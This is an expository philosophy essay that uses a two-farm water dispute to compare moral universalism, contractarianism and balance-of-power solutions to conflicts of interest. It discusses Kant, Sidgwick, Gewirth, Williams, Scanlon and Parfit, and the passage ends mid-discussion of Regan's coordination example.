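# Can a Shared Morality Resolve Conflicts of Interest, or Must Power Be Limited?

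## What does it mean to resolve a conflict of interest?

In moral and political philosophy, a conflict of interest is a situation in which two parties cannot both get all they want. (Lawyers use the phrase differently, for an official whose private stake may bias a judgement.) Neighbours have such conflicts over water, firms over markets, and states over territory. Philosophers have proposed two broad remedies. One is a morality that binds everybody. Its defenders think that if each person must take account of other people's interests, there is a right answer about who should give way, and decent people will act on it. The other is an arrangement in which nobody can do much harm to the rest. Its defenders suspect that a strong party will ignore the right answer when it is inconvenient.

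In *Theories of Justice* (1989), the political philosopher Brian Barry drew a similar distinction between two accounts of justice. In the first, justice arises because everyone gains from limits on the pursuit of self-interest. In the second, justice is a matter of impartiality. These accounts match the two remedies only loosely, since a person can want balanced power for entirely moral reasons, as anarchists usually do.

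### Two farms and a stream

Two farms share a stream. If the farmers build a dam together, it will yield benefits worth 100. If they don't agree, the upstream farm still gets 40, because the water reaches it first, and the downstream farm gets nothing. The pair (40, 0) is called the disagreement point. The dam adds 60 to the total, so any division of the 100 that gives the upstream farm more than 40 but less than 100 makes both farmers better off. Many divisions do this, and the farmers want different ones.

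Equal shares would be 50 each. The upstream farmer can object that he would then gain only 10 from the dam while his neighbour gained 50. He can hold out for more because he would lose less than she would if talks failed. Sharing the gain equally gives him 70 and her 30. The extra 20 is his threat advantage, the larger share a party can demand because it would lose less if talks failed. The downstream farmer can ask why an accident of geography should count for 40 before fairness is even discussed. If she has six people to feed and he has two, someone who gave equal weight to everybody's needs might assign her the larger share. The political philosopher John Rawls described what bare bargaining may produce as "to each according to his threat advantage". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* quotes the phrase as a warning about agreements with no constraints on where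 the parties start.

### Three tests

A resolution has to settle who should get what, give each farmer a reason to comply once the dam is standing, and keep working when circumstances change. The second requirement raises the compliance problem, which is why anyone should keep an agreement when they would benefit from breaking it. To see the third, suppose the farmers settle on 70 and 30, and five years later the downstream farmer sinks a well that would bring her 30 without the dam. The disagreement point is now (40, 30), so she gains nothing from the old deal, while an equal split of the remaining gain would give the farms 55 and 45. If the deal rested only on relative strength, she will want to reopen it.

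A modus vivendi is a settlement that the parties keep only because their present relative power makes it prudent. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) argued that a political order resting on self-interest or group interest alone can never be more than a modus vivendi, however cleverly its constitution is designed, because it depends on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". He presented this as a judgement, and whether such settlements are in fact short-lived is partly a historical question.

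*A Theory of Impartial Justice* (Cross, 2001) describes a related set of questions that Barry put to every theory of justice: what is the motive for behaving justly, what is the criterion of just rules, and how are the two connected? Barry thought that theories based on mutual advantage fail on the connection, because people who agree to rules for their own gain will then look for ways to cheat without getting caught. David Gauthier, who defends such a theory, replied that people do best over a lifetime if others trust them, and that the surest way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Jonathan Wolff doubted that anyone could settle this by reasoning alone, since the answer depends on how many people cheat and whether cheating spreads.

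Wolff also asked why a theory of justice should say anything about motivation. The question is fair, and it explains much of the misunderstanding between the two sides. "Divide by need" may be the correct answer to what the farmers owe each other, even though the upstream farmer laughs at it, but it doesn't yet help to get the dam built or keep it running. Defenders of a shared morality have mostly worked on what people owe each other and hoped that compliance would follow, while defenders of balanced power start with compliance and tend to accept whatever division results.

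### Pure conflict, mixed conflict and the prisoner's dilemma

How much an agreement can achieve depends on how far the parties' interests clash. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty on separate trains, out of contact, each choosing whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they pick the same one, the conflict is pure, because whatever helps one hurts the other. If both win by picking the same station, they have no conflict and only need to coordinate. If both win by meeting but each prefers a different station, the conflict is mixed. Schelling thought most real conflicts were mixed, and that pure conflict was a special case that would arise in "a war of complete extermination" and hardly anywhere else. He recalled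 that John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former British defence minister, told him he had never grasped, before reading the book, that conflict and common interest could be inseparable parts of one situation.

The farmers are in a mixed conflict because they disagree about the division but agree that some dam is better than none. In a pure conflict, no outcome is better for both sides, so a bargain can't benefit both, and only a moral principle, a coin toss or a fight could settle who yields.

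Two sides may fail to keep a deal even when both gain from it. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the prison story to make them accessible to psychologists.

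The farmers can fall into the same trap after agreeing on 70 and 30. Either can cheat by skimping on maintenance and drawing extra water at night. Suppose that if only one cheats, it gains 15 and the other farm loses 40, and that if both cheat, the dam fails and they return to the disagreement point. The upstream farm's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Downstream farmer keeps the deal | Downstream farmer cheats |
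|---|---|---|
| Upstream farmer keeps the deal | 70, 30 | 30, 45 |
| Upstream farmer cheats | 85, −10 | 40, 0 |

If his neighbour keeps the deal, the upstream farmer gets 85 by cheating and 70 by keeping it. If she cheats, he gets 40 by cheating and 30 by keeping it. She also does better by cheating whether he keeps the deal (45 against 30) or cheats (0 against −10). So both cheat, and they end with 40 and 0 when they could have had 70 and 30. Any payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma if, for each player, cheating alone is best, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual cheating, with cooperating alone worst. The players don't have to be equals or selfish. Two farmers who each meant to give all their money to a different charity would face the same payoffs.

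Suppose an official fines each cheat 20. The upstream farmer then gets 65 by cheating and 70 by keeping the deal if the downstream farmer keeps it, or 20 and 30 if she cheats. The fine changes her choice in the same way, so both keep the deal. A conscience can have the same effect. If each farmer would feel as bad about cheating as about losing 20, no official is necessary. But both must have this conscience. If only the downstream farmer has it, she keeps the deal, he cheats, and she ends with −10, which is worse than if they had never met. A third possibility is a self-enforcing arrangement, which each party has reason to keep without an outside enforcer, perhaps because the farmers must deal with each other again next year.

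### What the moral theories ask of the farmers

Moral universalism is the view that the same moral requirements, including concern for others' interests, bind everyone. Universalists disagree about what those requirements are. Some give everyone the same aim, called an agent-neutral aim, such as minimizing the number of children who die. Others allow agent-relative aims, which refer back to the person who has them, such as my aim that my own child lives.

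Contractualism, a universalist theory, holds that moral rules are those that people can justify to each person as an equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes T. M. Scanlon's version, in which an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To test a principle, we compare one person's objections with another's. The downstream farmer may object to a rule that lets whoever is upstream keep the advantage. Her objection succeeds if some alternative would burden nobody as heavily as that rule burdens her. If every alternative would burden someone else more heavily, she ought to withdraw her objection.

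Contractarianism, which descends from Thomas Hobbes, is the view that moral rules are those self-interested people would agree to for mutual advantage. Its defenders assume much less about human kindness than contractualists do. On their view, people accept limits because others can hurt them and because they gain from cooperating. Both schools talk of agreement and of justifying oneself to others, but a contractualist wants to do this for its own sake and a contractarian does it for the benefits it brings. In the farmers' case, the two schools differ mainly over the upstream farmer's head start of 40. A contractualist can ask whether the farmer has any claim to it, which is hard for a contractarian who refuses to bring in prior moral rules.

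The hard case for all these views is the amoralist, who understands moral claims but sees no reason to act on them. A universalist can tell the amoralist upstream that he is in the wrong, and a contractarian can tell him what, if anything, he stands to lose.

### Two ways of limiting power

If conscience is unreliable, the remaining option is to restrict what people can do, in one of two ways. The farmers could put themselves under a stronger authority, such as a water magistrate with bailiffs. Hobbes recommended this for whole societies, arguing that people should give a sovereign the right to judge their disputes. Or the farmers could disperse power so that nobody is strongest, for instance by fitting the sluice with two locks and each keeping one key. This is a balance of power, in which no party can impose its will on the rest. Many constitutional designers, including James Madison, combined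 the two methods by setting up an authority and then dividing it.

But the magistrate now holds the power the farmers feared in each other. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains why such power is a problem even when its holder behaves well. Domination, on his account, is being subject to a power that someone else can use at will, whether or not they use it. In his example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but chooses not to. The worker speaks freely, but only because the employer allows it. Pettit's test for adequate protection is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The downstream farmer lacks that protection if her neighbour can shut off the stream whenever he likes, even if he never has, and both farmers lack it if nobody can check the magistrate. Pettit thinks law is essential for defining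 people's basic liberties, though he allows that social norms and the prospect of ostracism may sometimes be enough to defend them.

Anarchists go further and hold that people should live without rulers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anarchism* (2017) traces the word "anarchism" to a negation of the Greek *arché*, or ruling power. Anarchists usually appeal to moral ideals, above all liberty and equality, and many hope people will make decisions by consensus. "Anarchy" is a separate, more neutral term for the absence of a common authority. Sovereign states are already in this condition, which Hobbes thought unbearable for individuals.

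### Melos and Glaucon

The dispute is at least as old as the Peloponnesian War. In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships against Melos, a small island that Spartans had colonised and that had tried to stay neutral. In the *Melian Dialogue*, the exchange Thucydides composed for the two sides, the Athenian envoys set aside all talk of rights because "the standard of justice depends on the equality of power to compel". The Melians therefore appealed to Athens's own interest, arguing that it should preserve a rule of fair dealing for those in danger because it might fall one day and need that rule itself. The Athenians said they would take the risk. After a siege the Melians surrendered, and the Athenians killed the grown men, enslaved the women and children and settled the island themselves.

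The Melians' argument was sensible, but it could persuade only a city that expected to be weak some day. Contractarianism has the same limit. If moral rules rest on mutual advantage, a party that neither needs nor fears the others has no reason to agree to the rules.

Some forty years later, Plato had Glaucon give a general version of this thought in *The Republic*. On the common view, Glaucon says, the best thing is to do injustice and escape punishment, and the worst is to suffer it without being able to retaliate. People who cannot secure the best or avoid the worst agree neither to do injustice nor to suffer it. Justice is this compromise, and a man strong enough to resist it "would be mad" to submit. To show that people keep the bargain only out of weakness, Glaucon tells of the shepherd Gyges, who found a ring that made him invisible, seduced the queen, killed the king and took the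 kingdom. If a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, he says, they would soon behave alike. This thought experiment isolates the compliance problem by removing every penalty at once, though it proves nothing about how actual people would act.

Glaucon does not believe the account himself and wants Socrates to refute it. His brother Adeimantus explains why a refutation would matter. If people had learned from childhood that injustice is the greatest evil a soul can contain, "every one would have been his own watchman", and nobody would have to guard against his neighbours. Adeimantus asks Socrates to show, without mentioning reputation, that injustice is the greatest evil.

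## Can reason show that everyone must care about other people's interests?

Adeimantus wanted a case against injustice that would still work when nobody was watching. The most ambitious attempts since then have tried to show that a person who ignores other people's interests makes a mistake in reasoning, whatever he wants. Capps and Pattinson, in *The Past, Present and Future of Ethical Rationalism*, call this position strong ethical rationalism. A weak ethical rationalist only works out which principle people must accept if they already believe in moral obligations. A weak argument is enough for the downstream farmer if her neighbour is a decent man who is unsure what he owes her. If he is an amoralist, she needs a strong argument, and it would influence him only if he minded being irrational.

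### Kant's test

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant held that we should act only on maxims that we could at the same time will as a law for everyone. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, including what they mean to do, in which circumstances and for what reason. Suppose the upstream farmer promises to leave the sluice alone at night, intending to open it whenever he would benefit. To test his maxim, he imagines a world where everybody makes false promises whenever they would benefit. Nobody in that world would believe a promise, so he would gain nothing by making one. He therefore can't consistently will both making his false promise and a world where everyone does the same.

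Refusing to help is a harder case, because a world where nobody helps anybody is easy to conceive. Kant argued that a rational person still couldn't will such a world, since anyone with purposes may need help in achieving them. But Scanlon points out in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* that if the argument depends only on what one can will without contradiction, it seems to require no more than giving other people's needs some weight.

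Scanlon does defend Kant against the familiar complaint that asking "what if everybody did that?" would forbid harmless acts. If everyone drove through Harvard Square at five o'clock every Wednesday morning, for example, there would be a terrible jam. But Kant's test applies to the maxim behind an act, and no trouble follows if everybody regards convenience as a good enough reason to drive there at that hour.

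The amoralist disputes that he must universalise at all. He can say that he is knowingly making an exception for himself. Kant's best reply, in the third part of the *Groundwork*, is that a being that acts for reasons must think of itself as free, and a free will needs a law that does not come from any particular desire. Kant thought the only candidate was the requirement to act on principles fit for everyone. Yet "each person should pursue his own advantage" also applies to everyone. The egoist need only admit that others have as much reason to follow it as he has; he needn't want them to follow it at his expense. Scanlon finds Kant's attempt to ground morality in rational agency unconvincing, and suspects that its appeal comes from the attractive idea of treating people as ends in themselves.

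### The point of view of the universe

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick started from principles he thought self-evident. One was that the good of any individual matters no more than the good of any other, from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". Another was that a rational being should aim at good generally, not only at part of it. Together they imply that I should care about another person's good as much as my own, except where it is smaller, less certain or harder for me to bring about. Since Sidgwick thought happiness was the only ultimate good, he arrived at utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest total happiness.

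Sidgwick admitted that some egoists could resist this argument. If an egoist says that his happiness is a good thing for the world to contain, Sidgwick can ask why an equal amount of happiness in someone else is not as good. But the egoist may say only that he ought to pursue his own happiness, and make no claim about the world. Sidgwick did not think such a person was confused. He called the distinction between individuals "real and fundamental", and thought it reasonable for each of us to have a special concern for how our own life goes.

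Sidgwick therefore found egoism and impartial benevolence both reasonable, but could not show that they would always require the same acts. They would if a God rewarded virtue, but he could not prove that such a God existed. He ended the first edition by declaring the search for a perfectly rational ideal of conduct "foredoomed to inevitable failure", and Harrison writes in *The sanctions of utilitarianism* that Sidgwick admitted his whole work was a failure. Sidgwick rewrote the ending in later editions but left the problem unresolved.

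Brink (1988), in *Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason*, suggests a less gloomy reading, in which utilitarianism may be the correct theory of morality and egoism the correct theory of what it is rational for an individual to do. This removes the contradiction between the two theories, but it allows an amoralist to agree that he is acting wrongly and still say that he has no good reason to stop.

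Sidgwick's principles also don't establish utilitarianism. He argued that duties such as keeping promises fail his tests for self-evidence, while his own principles pass. Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, replies that Sidgwick lacked a clear idea of a duty that holds other things being equal, an idea W. D. Ross later supplied. If promises create duties of this kind, someone can accept that everybody's good matters and still hold that other things matter too.

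Peter Singer, a utilitarian who follows Sidgwick, is best known for a 1972 example. If I would ruin my clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond, he argued, I should also give up comparable things to save a child far away, because distance makes no moral difference. This argument is powerful for people who already think they must save the nearer child. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued against egoism directly. They said natural selection would have made us favour ourselves whether or not egoism was true, so our confidence in egoism is poor evidence for it. In their view, selection less easily explains the belief that a stranger's good counts equally, which is more likely to be a product of reason. But a belief can be true even if selection explains why we hold it. Selection also gave us the conviction that our own pain is bad,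 and the impartial principle would have no content without some such conviction.

### Other people and other times

The egoist relies on Sidgwick's claim that the distinction between persons is fundamental. Derek Parfit attacked this claim in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose surgeons transplant each half of my brain into a different body, and two people wake up with my memories and character. I can't be both of them, since they are two people, and nothing favours one over the other. Yet if only one half had survived, most of us would say that I had survived, so it seems odd to say that I die when both halves survive. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connection and continuity, whether or not the later person is me. These connections come in degrees, and mine to the old man I may become could be quite weak. Parfit wrote that accepting this view made other people seem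 closer to him.

Critics dispute the next step, from a less unified self to concern for others. Someone who finds that his life is less unified than he thought might simply care less about his old age. And however loose my ties to myself next year, they are much closer than my ties to a neighbour. I think Parfit's argument is more a challenge to the egoist than a proof of altruism. Sidgwick had already posed that challenge: if the egoist may ask why he should give up his happiness for someone else's, another person may ask why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one later.

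Nagel (1970), in *The possibility of altruism*, turned this comparison into an argument. I have a reason now to prevent pain I will feel next week, even if I have no present desire to prevent it. If I deny this, I fail to see the present as just one time among others. In the same way, if I think that only my own pain gives me reasons, I fail to see myself as just one person among others who are equally real.

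Nagel argued that when I judge that I should relieve my pain, I accept a justification for acting, and this can move me to act. He thought I must be able to make the same judgement about myself impersonally, as I would about anyone in my position, without losing any of its content. But if the pain gives a reason only to the person who has it, then when I look at that person impersonally, I can see that he has a reason without accepting any justification for wanting his pain to stop. He concluded that the reason must be agent-neutral, a reason for anyone to want the pain to end. Thomas's *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* presents the charge against the moral sceptic as implicit solipsism, the belief that one is the only conscious being.

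The egoist can deny that impersonal judgements must have this power to motivate. "Everyone has a reason to relieve his own pain" is an impersonal judgement, and he can believe it while accepting that his neighbour's pain is as real as his. Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, considers egoism wicked but very hard to refute.

Nagel later abandoned the argument for a simpler one. In the lectures *The Limits of Objectivity* (Nagel, 1979), he imagines a hospital patient with severe burns who understands why he and his groaning neighbour each have a reason to take a painkiller, but asks how his neighbour's pain could give anybody else a reason. Nagel calls the question "crazy". In *Pleasure and Pain* (Nagel, 1986), he held that we perceive pain as bad without having to think about whose it is, but that many other reasons remain agent-relative. On this view the upstream farmer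 has a reason to care whether his neighbour's children are thirsty, and perhaps none to care about her ambition to own the best orchard in the valley. Most people will find that plausible, but it relies on how pain strikes us, and an amoralist may report that it does not strike him that way.

### From "I need this" to "you must let me have it"

Alan Gewirth wanted a proof that would work on such a person. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he began with action, since even an amoralist acts, and asked what anyone who acts must accept from his own standpoint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the reasoning in five claims that each agent must make:

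1. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
2. I must have freedom and well-being.
3. Other people should not interfere with my having them.
4. I have rights to freedom and well-being.
5. All agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

Gewirth's argument starts with a non-moral sense of "good", in which a burglar thinks his purpose is good because he thinks it worth pursuing. It concludes with what he called the Principle of Generic Consistency, that we should respect the rights to freedom and well-being of everyone our actions affect. Freedom here means controlling one's behaviour by unforced choice, and well-being covers life, health, food and whatever else people generally need to act successfully.

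The right in the fourth claim is only prudential. Pomona College's *Gewirth's Ethical Rationalism* (2019) explains it as a statement of what I need from others to achieve my aims, which puts no moral duty on them. The philosopher Martin Golding said he could not grasp the idea. Gewirth replied that philosophers had long accepted a prudential "ought" based on a person's own interests, and he saw no reason why a right could not have the same basis.

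Most of the difficulty is in the step from "I must have this" to "others should not interfere". Gewirth defended this step by contradiction. If I deny that others should leave my freedom and well-being alone, I accept that they may take them away, and therefore that it is permissible for me to go without them. But I can't accept that, because I need them for anything I might do.

The egoist can answer with an example from chess. I must protect my queen, but I readily accept that my opponent may take it. My "must" refers to what I need to do to win, and "may" refers to what he has reason to do. The upstream farmer can likewise insist that he needs water, and fight for it, without thinking that his neighbour ought to leave it to him.

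Bauhn's *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) collects several versions of this objection. R. M. Hare argued that what other people prudentially ought to do depends on their interests, not mine. Christopher McMahon found it mysterious how my needing something could give anyone else a reason to help me keep it. According to James Sterba, if we generalise a prudential right, each agent may look after himself and nobody owes anybody anything.

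Gewirth replied that Hare had put the word "prudentially" in the wrong place. The agent is demanding, for the sake of her own purposes, that others leave her alone, not telling them what would be good for them. In a related reply to McMahon, Bauhn argues that you have to make the same demand as I do on the same ground, and that consistency then commits you to respecting mine. The argument does not depend on my need giving you a reason.

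The legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld has worked on this argument for more than thirty years, and his book *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991) discusses objections to it over nearly 300 pages. His defence relies heavily on what Gewirthians call the argument from the sufficiency of agency. Suppose the upstream farmer says that he has rights to freedom and well-being because he owns the higher land. He must then accept that he would not have these rights without the land. But if Gewirth is correct so far, the farmer has to claim them simply because he acts, so he would have to claim them even if he had no land. For the same reason, he cannot base the rights on strength, intelligence or anything else that some agents lack. He can therefore base them only on being an agent, and his neighbour is an agent too.

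This argument works well against a farmer who thinks he has rights because he is special, but less clearly against one who never claimed a right that others had to recognise. If his demand means "by my standards, you ought not to interfere", then generalising it gives "by your standards, I ought not to interfere with you", which he can accept without being bound by it. If he means that she ought not to interfere, whatever anyone's standards, then generalising his demand does bind him. But his needs alone don't seem to commit him to a claim that strong.

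Beyleveld replies that the farmer can't avoid the argument by adding "by my standards." The farmer reasons from his own interests only because every agent must either take the necessary means to his ends or give up the ends. Reason requires this of him as an agent, before any interest peculiar to him. In a later version, which Capps and Pattinson summarise, Beyleveld relies on a distinction between two kinds of universality. A commitment is distributively universal if I must claim something for myself and you must claim it for yourself. It is collectively universal if I must also act in accord with what you must claim. Kenneth Westphal, a sympathetic critic, accepts distributive universality but has reservations about collective universality. Beyleveld holds that I can't understand myself as this particular agent without understanding myself as an agent, so I have to make my own commitments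 consistent with those that every agent has.

Capps and Pattinson find this compelling, but the chess example raises a doubt. Each player understands the other's position completely and knows he would want what the other wants if he were in the other's seat, yet neither has to help. Beyleveld would say that agency, unlike chess, is not optional. That is true, but being unable to leave a contest does not oblige anyone to take the other side's needs as his own.

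Bauhn tries to strengthen the argument with a richer idea of prudence. A prudent person knows that her purposes may change, so she identifies with what he calls a generic agent, someone who wants to succeed in action generally. This explains why she would value her freedom and health more than the means to any one project. But she has generalised only over the purposes she might have herself, not over people.

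The argument is stronger when addressed to people who already believe that others deserve equal concern and respect. Beyleveld's version for them holds that this concern should first protect the things every agent needs. This is only weak ethical rationalism because it requires that belief, but human rights documents state or imply it.

### Williams's challenge and Korsgaard's answer

Bernard Williams thought that arguments against the amoralist rested on a mistaken idea of what a reason is. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) contrasts his view with Kant's. Kant thought that knowing an act to be right gives me a reason to do it, whatever I desire, but Williams thought that a reason can motivate me only if it connects with a motive I already have. He saw no sense in calling a consideration my reason if it could never move me, however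 well I deliberated, because it could never explain anything I did.

He interpreted "motive" broadly, to include loyalties, projects and emotional habits, and he allowed for mistaken beliefs. A man who wants a gin and tonic and thinks the petrol in front of him is gin has no reason to drink the petrol. People can also find reasons they had missed. If the upstream farmer would feel sorry for his neighbour's children once he properly imagined their situation, he has a reason to share the water now.

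But if no amount of clear thinking would move him, on Williams's view he has no such reason. We can still call him selfish or brutal, and we can stop him, but we can't truthfully tell him that he has overlooked a reason.

Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, replied that doubts about whether reason can motivate us always depend on doubts about what reason requires. People sometimes fail to act on reasons they plainly have. Someone in a rage may not take the obvious means to his own ends, but we conclude that he is being irrational, not that he no longer has a reason to take them. So a reason need only be able to move a person insofar as he is rational. If reason does require concern for others, the amoralist's indifference is a fault in him and not evidence against the requirement.

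I think this is right as far as it goes, so Williams needs more than the example of an unmoved amoralist to make his case. But Korsgaard's condition is helpful only if we can say independently what being rational involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* warns that some conditions of this kind are trivially true, such as that a person would be moved by a reason if he were moved by all the reasons he has.

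Korsgaard later tried to supply the missing content by arguing that to act for reasons at all, I must value my own humanity, and that since reasons are public, I must value other people's too. She drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can be no private language, and criticised Gewirth for treating reasons as essentially private. Beyleveld, in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, denies that Gewirth did so and thinks her appeal to Wittgenstein is misdirected. The appeal does seem to prove too little, since you can understand my reasons without being required to act on them. In *Korsgaard’s Other Argument for Interpersonal Morality*, de Maagt (2018) concludes that a second argument of hers, from the sufficiency of agency, also fails, though he leaves open that somebody else's version might succeed.

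Scanlon thinks we should accept moral standards because we have good reason to want to live with others on terms we can justify to them. He no longer looks for a deeper justification. He admits that this one may seem too weak, and calls claims about reasons "the bedrock (or perhaps I should say the shifting sand)" on which we have to stand. An amoralist can reject these standards. Nobody has yet shown that he must accept them, and Williams's argument shows that he is entitled to reject them only if Williams is right about reasons.

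### Three ways to divide the water

Universalists who agree that everyone counts can still disagree about how to divide the dam's 100 between the two people upstream and the six downstream. Without the dam, the two upstream would have 40 and the six downstream would have nothing.

A utilitarian looks for the division that does the most good in total. If everyone has similar needs, and each extra unit helps a person less than the one before, the best division is 12.5 per person, which gives the upstream farm 25 and the downstream farm 75. The upstream farmer is then worse off than if the dam had never been built. His head start gives him no claim to a larger share, but if he would refuse to build for less than 41, the utilitarian will prefer a split of 41 and 59 to having no dam.

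Kant's test counts against the maxim of taking whatever one's position allows, since the upstream farmer could hardly will it as a law for people living further up the stream, but the test doesn't determine how much each side should get. Gewirth's version of Kantian ethics is more definite, because it ranks what agents need. Things necessary for life come first, then things necessary to keep what one has achieved, then things that would let one achieve more. Suppose each person needs 8 to stay alive and healthy. The downstream household then has a first claim to 48. The upstream farmer can keep the 40 that supports his present way of life, since the dam provides enough for both, and they can bargain honestly over the remaining 12. For a Gewirthian, the duty to help applies only when people can't secure what they need by their own efforts, and only when helping wouldn't deprive the helper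 of something equally necessary.

A contractualist compares objections one person at a time, whereas a utilitarian adds up everyone's gains and losses. Under a 50-50 division between the two people upstream and the six downstream, each person upstream gets 25 and each person downstream gets about 8.3. Moving to equal shares per head would take 12.5 from each person upstream and give each person downstream about 4.2 more. The contractualist has to ask whether someone living on 8.3, barely above what she needs, has a stronger objection than someone who would drop from 25 to 12.5. Scanlon is inclined to think that the strength of a person's reason can depend on how badly off she would otherwise be, which favours the people downstream, but this is a judgement about reasons that no formula settles.

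Parfit thought Scanlon's theory would demand too much. In one of his cases, Grey could give White an organ, losing a few years of life and giving White many more. Parfit took Scanlon's theory to imply that Grey must do so. Scanlon answers that we have to consider what living under such a rule would be like. If White could claim the organ because he would benefit more, he would have to give it up as soon as someone came along who would benefit more than he did. Likewise, if the downstream farmer could take more water whenever she needed it more, a still needier family could settle below her and take it away. Both farmers have reason to want a share they can plan around, and the upstream farmer might reasonably insist on a guaranteed share larger than 25. Scanlon concedes that his theory still appears to ask more of people than many of us think we owe.

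Scanlon and the utilitarian disagree more as the numbers grow. Suppose a large town below the farms wants the water for swimming pools, and taking it would leave one person with nothing to drink. If the town is big enough, its residents' small pleasures will add up to more than that person's life, and a utilitarian who simply adds up well-being must let them take the water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon does not allow many lesser complaints to outweigh one person's more serious one, so the town could not take the water however many people wanted to swim.

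## Would people who shared one morality still come into conflict?

Utilitarians, Kantians and contractualists would divide the farmers' water differently, but disagreement about ethics is not the only source of conflict among decent people. Several philosophers have asked what could still go wrong if everyone accepted the same morality and acted on it. They have found many problems, though some are easy to repair.

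### Two parents who both do right

Most people believe that they owe more to their own children, friends and clients than to strangers. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, called this common-sense morality and showed that when everyone follows it perfectly, the people to whom they owe the most can all end up worse off. In one of his cases, two parents cannot communicate, and each of their children faces two harms. Each parent can save either their own child from the lesser harm or the other's child from the greater one. Call the parents Ana and Ben, and suppose the lesser harm is four days of pain and the greater is six. The table gives the days of pain for Ana's child, then for Ben's.

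| | Ben protects his own child | Ben protects Ana's child |
|---|---|---|
| Ana protects her own child | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Ana protects Ben's child | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana's child suffers for four fewer days if Ana protects her own child, and the same is true for Ben and his. So if both do what common-sense morality asks, each child is in pain for six days instead of the four it would have suffered if both had ignored that morality. This is the farmers' prisoner's dilemma again, with each parent devoted to a different child. Parfit found the same pattern among lawyers who each put their own client first and governments that each put their own citizens first.

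He called a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone in a group follows it successfully, the aims it gives each person will be achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. This can happen when a theory gives different people different aims, each person's success depends partly on what others do, and nobody's choice influences anyone else's.

Dilemmas like the parents' can't arise under a theory that gives everyone a common aim. If Ana and Ben both want children to suffer as little as possible, no matter whose children they are, each will prevent six days of pain rather than four, and both children will be better off. More generally, if people's acts together produce the best outcome by a shared standard, nobody could have improved on it by acting differently, so everybody has done what the theory asks. A shared morality therefore removes such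 dilemmas only if it gives everyone the same agent-neutral aims, at least in those cases, and agreeing that all parents should put their own children first doesn't do that.

Parfit thought that such cases refute part of common-sense morality. An egoist can dismiss the prisoner's dilemma because egoism is advice for individuals, and each prisoner did as well for himself as he could. But on most views a morality has to answer the question of how we should all act, and "each protect your own" is a bad answer for Ana and Ben. Adams (1989), reviewing the book, strongly disagreed that common-sense morality "fails in its own terms". Its defenders might say that Ana and Ben did their duty and that the result, though sad, doesn't count against them. Parfit's reply was that parents have a duty to protect their children partly because it matters whether the children get hurt. If it didn't, the duty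 would be a pointless test of obedience. That is hard to deny when the harm is serious.

If Ana and Ben could talk, common-sense morality would itself offer a solution. Each could promise to protect the other's child if the other promised the same, and each ought to do so because it is the best thing they can do for their own child. This would resolve the conflict if everyone kept their promises. Larger groups have more trouble, because it is harder for everyone to promise and to know who has.

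For those cases Parfit proposed that each person should do their part if they believe enough others will. Imagine a village of twenty fishing families with one child each. A parent who limits her catch has ten fewer meals for her own child, but leaves enough fish in the lake to give every child in the village, including hers, one more. If she is the only one to limit her catch, her child ends up with nine fewer meals. If eleven parents do, each of their children gets one more meal than if nobody had, so eleven is the threshold. But any of the eleven could still gain nine meals for her child by dropping out, so love for her child will not keep her in the scheme. To stay, she has to accept the revised morality and believe that at least ten others are acting on it.

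Parfit did not claim to show that people should give up all special concern for their own. His argument appeals to aims people already have, and it works only where everyone in the group would achieve those aims better if all of them changed. Somebody rich enough never to need a stranger's help might do worse under a wholly agent-neutral morality, and common-sense morality gives him no reason to accept the loss. Parfit also did not want parents to stop loving their children. If two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save one of their own or three of the other's, loving parents will probably each save one of their own, so two children live when six could have. Parfit accepted this as a result of parents' love, so even he would not want people to be fully disposed to follow the morality that avoids the dilemma.

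### Two utilitarians and two buttons

Shared aims do not guarantee the best result either. Act utilitarianism tells each person to do whatever will have the best consequences, given what everyone else does. In *Utilitarianism and co-operation*, Regan tried to resolve a contradiction that critics had found in utilitarianism. In his standard example, two agents, Whiff and Poof, can each push a button or leave it alone. Suppose the outcome is worth 10 units of value if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does.

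| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. Whiff would reduce the total from 6 to 0 by pushing alone, so he is right not to push, and the same is true of Poof. Each has done what act utilitarianism requires, yet the total is 4 units lower than they could have achieved together.

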